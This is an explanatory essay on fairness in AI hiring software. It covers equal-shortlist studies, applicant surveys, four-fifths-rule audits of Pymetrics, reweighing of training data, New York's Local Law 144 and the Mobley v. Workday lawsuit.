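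The best reply is that blind hiring has a narrower purpose, which is to stop recruiters from rejecting people because of their names. It can do this without abolishing race as a social system, and field experiments show that names do affect callbacks. *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?* uses a similarly narrow definition of nondiscrimination, under which people with the same relevant properties should have the same likelihood of an outcome. Drage and Mackereth themselves accept that AI tools may help employers recruit more diverse staff. Their evidence comes from advertising, mostly for products that infer personality from faces and voices, so it has little bearing on an anonymous coding test.

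The reply does not fully answer their objection, because someone has to decide which properties are relevant. If a screener rewards unpaid internships, two applicants with the same internships get the same score, but an applicant who could not afford to work for free gets a lower one. Hiding names does not change this, and whether the lower score is unfair depends on which of the paper's meanings of equity the designer has chosen.

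### Equal shortlists and final hires

Employers can also intervene more directly by requiring a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) examined how this requirement affects who is hired, using records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. They conclude that the effect depends on how closely the screening software and the hiring manager agree.

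Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a job, and the two groups' scores have the same distribution. The software shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women, and the manager hires four people from the list. If she judges applicants exactly as the software does, she hires the four highest scorers among all 100, and on average 30% of them are women. The equal shortlist makes no difference in this case, because those four would have made any shortlist of reasonable length. If her judgement is unrelated to the software's, everyone on the shortlist is equally likely to be hired, so on average half of her hires are women.

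Real managers fall between these extremes. The researchers trained one model to predict which applicants passed screening and another to predict which of them passed the first interview. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers used the results to estimate the effect of equal shortlists on jobs for which fewer than half of the applicants were women.

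| Jobs | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on equal shortlist | Women among finalists (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis call the improvement modest, and it falls well short of parity. But without the equal shortlist, women's share of finalists would have equaled their share of applicants. In engineering, the policy raised their share of finalists from 23% to 36%, the largest gain of any job category. That would be a considerable change for most technology companies.

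To improve on this, they propose software that still shortlists equal numbers of men and women, but chooses men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. This produced the highest share of women among the seven screening methods they simulated, with little loss in the quality of hires. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on the share of women, because the records contained no measure of job performance and the researchers had to generate artificial quality scores.

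No company tried any of this for the study. The estimates in the table assume managers are unbiased, and the whole study assumes they do not change their behaviour when they learn about the policy. A manager who suspects women reached the shortlist under a lower standard might judge them more harshly. The study also covers only gender, so it cannot show how much an equal shortlist would help Black or Latinx applicants.

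The effect of blind hiring would depend on why women in these companies' records were more likely than men to pass screening. If the women were better qualified, hiding gender would make little difference. But if recruiters were deliberately favouring women to correct an imbalance, hiding gender would prevent that, and fewer women would reach the interview.

### What applicants consider fair

Under design justice, developers should listen to the people a system affects, and researchers have begun to ask applicants about hiring software. Yarger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee in which participants thought humans made fairer decisions than algorithms when hiring and evaluating workers. The participants expected an algorithm to rely on keywords and miss qualities that are hard to measure, and they trusted a human manager to recognise merit. Yarger and colleagues also cite a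 study by Woodruff and colleagues in which almost half of the participants considered unfair treatment by a hiring algorithm a moderate or severe problem, and Black participants gave it the highest severity ratings.

These opinions are not evidence that human recruiters are fairer, and the field experiments suggest that trust in recruiters is often misplaced. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of a personality-based algorithm, cites earlier research which found that people consider algorithms less prone to bias than humans but also less fair. People evidently judge fairness by more than whether the result is unbiased.

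Girona and Yarger studied this in the 2024 follow-up, which Payton did not co-author. They recruited 47 computing students at one American university, held two focus groups of 23 and 24, and interviewed ten of the students again. About 22 participants were Black and 37 were women, but only two were Latinx, so the study provides very little evidence about the group furthest from parity in IT.

The students' opinions depended on the task. Most thought that a person and an algorithm would judge a résumé about equally fairly, since both look for basic information. Some welcomed automated screening because it might let an employer consider more people. The students also generally accepted automated coding tests, and one said that "you either know how to code or you don't".

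Students worried that automated video interview software would misread darker skin, unfamiliar speech or culturally different reactions, and some had struggled to light their faces well enough for the camera. They also wanted to build rapport with an interviewer and learn about the company, and they objected to algorithms making final decisions with no person to reconsider them. A few, however, thought software might be less prejudiced than a human interviewer.

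The researchers showed the students a video about HireVue before the discussion, which may have drawn their attention to video interviews. HireVue had stopped using AI to analyse video by 2022, according to Drage and Mackereth, though other companies continued to sell such products. The study is most useful as a guide to what developers should ask about. A team could easily miss problems with lighting and skin tone, for instance, if nobody on it had experienced them.

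A larger survey supports the distinction between tasks. In *Navigating Automated Hiring*, Armstrong and Metaxa (2025) questioned 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia. Each student rated 15 scenarios, which combined three kinds of assessment (coding tests, résumés and interviews) with five levels of automation, from humans alone to AI alone. Students rated AI alone lowest for every kind of assessment, but they tolerated AI more in coding tests than in interviews.

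They also preferred having humans check the AI's rejections rather than its acceptances, by about half a point on a five-point scale. One student said that rejecting a deserving applicant is much worse than advancing an undeserving one. Employers have the opposite incentive, because a bad hire costs them money and they rarely hear about the good candidates they turned away. Reviewing rejections would therefore be a concession to applicants, provided the reviewers did more than approve the software's choices.

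Armstrong and Metaxa found no significant differences in these ratings by race, gender or family income. This result does not contradict Girona and Yarger's finding that Black and Latinx students had particular concerns about video interviews. Only 46 of the 448 students identified as Black and 18 as Latinx, and a rating of overall fairness cannot show a specific worry about lighting or accent.

The survey also found that students who used referrals for a larger share of their applications were more likely to have received a job offer, as were students from richer families. Adding keywords to a résumé and practising coding tests made no significant difference. These are correlations from a survey in the autumn, before some students had finished looking for work, so they do not prove that a referral leads to a job offer. But a referral sometimes lets an applicant bypass automated screening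 entirely, and in those cases even a perfectly fair screener does not affect who gets the interview.

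## Auditing hiring software and repairing its data

The paper's other remedy is to check hiring software for bias and correct the data behind it. Yarger and colleagues conclude that even well-intentioned algorithms are not neutral and need audits for "morally and legally unacceptable" decisions. An audit checks a system's data or results for unequal treatment of groups. The authors also argue that data is just one tool for recruiters and that human expertise is still necessary.

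They name four tools that companies had built to examine AI models:

- Google's What-If Tool lets a developer change the details of an example and see how the model's prediction changes.
- IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a collection of fairness measures and methods for correcting models.
- IBM's FactSheets for AI are documents in which a developer records how it built and tested a model.
- Audit-AI, from the assessment company Pymetrics, compares how often a model selects people from different groups.

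The paper lists these tools in one sentence and does not compare them. It does not specify who should conduct an audit, what they should measure, how often to repeat it, or what an employer must do if its software fails. It also gives no test for identifying a decision that is legal but morally unacceptable.

The claim about human expertise is equally brief, and it is somewhat at odds with a source the authors cite. Scott Highhouse argued in 2008 that people resist hiring technology partly because they believe human judgement can predict job performance almost perfectly. Human reviewers also mostly failed to catch biased recommendations in the University of Washington studies. Human experts are probably more useful for deciding what the software should measure and investigating bad audit results than for approving its recommendations one at a time.

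### The four-fifths rule and the level of analysis

Auditors can test hiring software with the four-fifths rule, which dates from US federal guidelines of 1978. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If a model recommends 50% of White applicants, it has to recommend at least 40% of Black applicants to pass.

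The difference should also be statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance. A low ratio can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. A good ratio also does not show that the software chose the right people, because a model that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

The result can depend on whether the auditor examines each job separately or combines them. The table gives a hypothetical example of software that screens applicants for two jobs.

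| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.91 |
| A and B combined | 100 of 200 (50%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 0.85 |

The software fails the audit for job A and passes for job B. It also passes when the auditor combines the jobs, because the good result for job B hides the bad one for Black applicants to job A.

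Examining each job separately makes the samples smaller. If only ten White and ten Black applicants had applied for job A, recommending five of the White applicants and three of the Black applicants would give the same ratio of 0.60, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will also find some that fail by chance, and has to correct for the number of tests.

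### What researchers found at Pymetrics

The 2019 paper listed Pymetrics' audit tool as a remedy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of hiring software, analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through the company between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

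Pymetrics screens applicants using online games instead of résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications each and recruiters could not have read them all. The researchers did not know whom the employers eventually hired.

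When the researchers combined all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, and every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported the same result. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact in some of them. For Black applicants, they could test the 772 positions for which enough people had reported their race. They found adverse impact in 136 of these, or 82 (10.62%) after correcting for the number of tests. The corrected figure for Asian applicants was 47 of 883 positions (5.32%).

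The 82 positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. If the software had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

Bommasani and colleagues also give separate results for computer and mathematical jobs, the closest category to the IT work that concerns Yarger and colleagues.

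| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction | Ratio for all positions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48 | 15 (31%) | 8 (17%) | 0.81 |
| Asian | 61 | 8 (13%) | 7 (11%) | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 38 | 5 (13%) | 1 (3%) | 0.88 |
| White | 53 | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) | 0.99 |

Black applicants did worse in computing than in the full dataset, but the combined ratio of 0.81 narrowly passes. The results for Asian applicants are a reason to audit for more groups than the 2019 paper discusses.

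Women as a group faced adverse impact in only 1.75% of the positions tested. But when the researchers divided applicants by both race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that had an adverse impact on Black women.

Nobody has established why the games produced these differences. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and Bana says people in poverty may treat risk differently from people who have never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees whose results the models learned from were not very diverse.

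Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that Pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint on its training data and still have an adverse impact on later applicants, so an auditor needs to check results after an employer starts using the software. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

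The study has important limits. Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Only 16% reported living in the United States, so the researchers applied an American rule to many people whom American law may not cover. Game-based tests may also behave differently from résumé screeners. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline and colleagues found in an experiment that 7% of positions discriminated against distinctively Black names, though this percentage measures something different from the study's.

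### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also examined what happens when many employers buy hiring software from one company. Among applicants for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, 4%, or about 21, received none.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers compared these rates with what they would expect if each decision were independent. The software rejected 42% of applications on average. As a rough guide, four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections for about 3% of applicants. The observed rates were significantly higher than the researchers' more exact baseline at every number of applications. The researchers found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data, which came from employers that did not share a single screening company.

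One likely reason is that Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so a person who plays badly once takes the same results to every employer that uses the service during that time. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, though few applicants encountered the same one twice.

The researchers then had Pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 of them. At least 52 models recommended each person, so everyone was acceptable to at least one employer. But in a simulation where people applied for more jobs similar to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

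These repeated rejections are not necessarily mistakes. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, and a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. But the four-fifths rule cannot detect them, because it compares groups. Software could satisfy the rule for every group in every job and still repeatedly reject the same individuals.

### Repairing the training data

An audit can find a bias without fixing it. Yarger and colleagues mention that developers can correct training data before building a model by giving more weight to underrepresented groups or by duplicating their records. Giving a record a weight of nine has the same effect as including nine copies of it.

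Making the groups the same size does not change their hiring rates. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, recruiters hired 45 of 90 men and 2 of 10 women. If a developer gives each woman a weight of nine, the women count as 90 applicants, of whom 18 were hired, so the hiring rates are still 50% for men and 20% for women. A model trained on these data would also still penalize applicants who list the women's club, because their hiring rate is 20%, compared with 40% for other applicants.

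A better method, called reweighing, takes account of both group and outcome. IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes it. The weight for each combination is

*w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)*

Here P(group) is the group's share of all applicants, P(outcome) is the share with that outcome, and P(group, outcome) is the share who are in the group and have that outcome. The numerator is what P(group, outcome) would be if hiring were unrelated to gender. Women are 10% of all applicants, recruiters hired 47% of all applicants, and the women they hired are 2% of all applicants, so the weight for a hired woman is 0.10 × 0.47 / 0.02 = 2.35.

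| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 2.35 | 4.7 |
| Women, rejected | 8 | 0.66 | 5.3 |
| Men, hired | 45 | 0.94 | 42.3 |
| Men, rejected | 45 | 1.06 | 47.7 |

The hiring rate is now 47% for both groups (4.7 of 10 women and 42.3 of 90 men). The penalty for the women's club also disappears, since the rate is 47% with or without the club.

The simpler method is more useful when the bias comes only from unequal numbers of men and women in the data. Amazon's tool, for example, may have favored applicants who resembled past applicants. If so, giving women's résumés more weight would have reduced the advantage of resembling a man. Developers therefore need to know how the bias arose before they choose a repair.

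Neither method adds information about the women whom recruiters rejected. Some of the eight might have been excellent programmers, but the records don't show which. If the recruiters hired the two women because their résumés looked like men's, reweighing would train the model to prefer women with such résumés. Reweighing also treats equal hiring rates as the correct result. In the example, 47% would be too low if the women were better qualified than the men, and too high if they were less qualified.

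Reweighing also requires the developer to know each applicant's group, but most Pymetrics applicants did not report their race. Reweighing cannot help people who never applied.

In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they perform, which can supply some of the missing information. This resembles the bandit model that Li and colleagues tested, which favoured applicants the company knew little about. This approach costs more than changing weights in a spreadsheet, but it can reveal good applicants whom the software would have rejected.

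### Audits and the law in late 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 settles some of the questions the paper leaves open. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the software for disparate impact by race and gender no more than a year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary on its website. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

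Pymetrics passed an audit under this law in June 2023. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. Pymetrics did the testing itself, and BABL AI reviewed its methods, documents and samples of its data. The figures combined applications for jobs at many employers in 2022, the last year of Bommasani and colleagues' study. BABL AI said it had not certified the software as free of bias.

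The media company Paramount published this summary on its website, but an applicant who read it would learn nothing about Paramount's own jobs. Bommasani and colleagues report that the city's guidance lets a software company supply combined data from several employers, and that the official example appears to merge them. They recommend auditing each position separately. Bana told Smith that companies buying a product tend to take its audit at face value. A misleading pass may therefore be worse than no audit if it stops an employer from checking its own results.

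Compliance is also hard to measure. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so when an audit is missing, the employer may be breaking the law or may think the law does not apply. Lucas Wright and colleagues, whose 2024 study Bommasani and colleagues cite, call this "null compliance". The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but it has to identify the violations first.

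Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in hiring and other important decisions, and has since revised it. Mills reports that a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the basis for the four-fifths rule and for disparate impact claims, in which applicants challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer did not intend it to. A 2025 executive order from President Trump put this kind of liability under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its effect on employment policy was still unclear. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But if federal agencies bring fewer cases, employers will have less reason to pay for a careful audit, and the legal risk that Yarger and colleagues emphasise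 will depend more on states and private lawsuits.

The most important of these lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants accuse the software company of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did so. Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge allowed these claims because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

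On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. It argues that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer chooses which features to turn on, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

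The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over contained no ages. Without such data, neither a court nor an auditor can calculate an impact ratio. The judge will hear the company's arguments on March 9, 2027.
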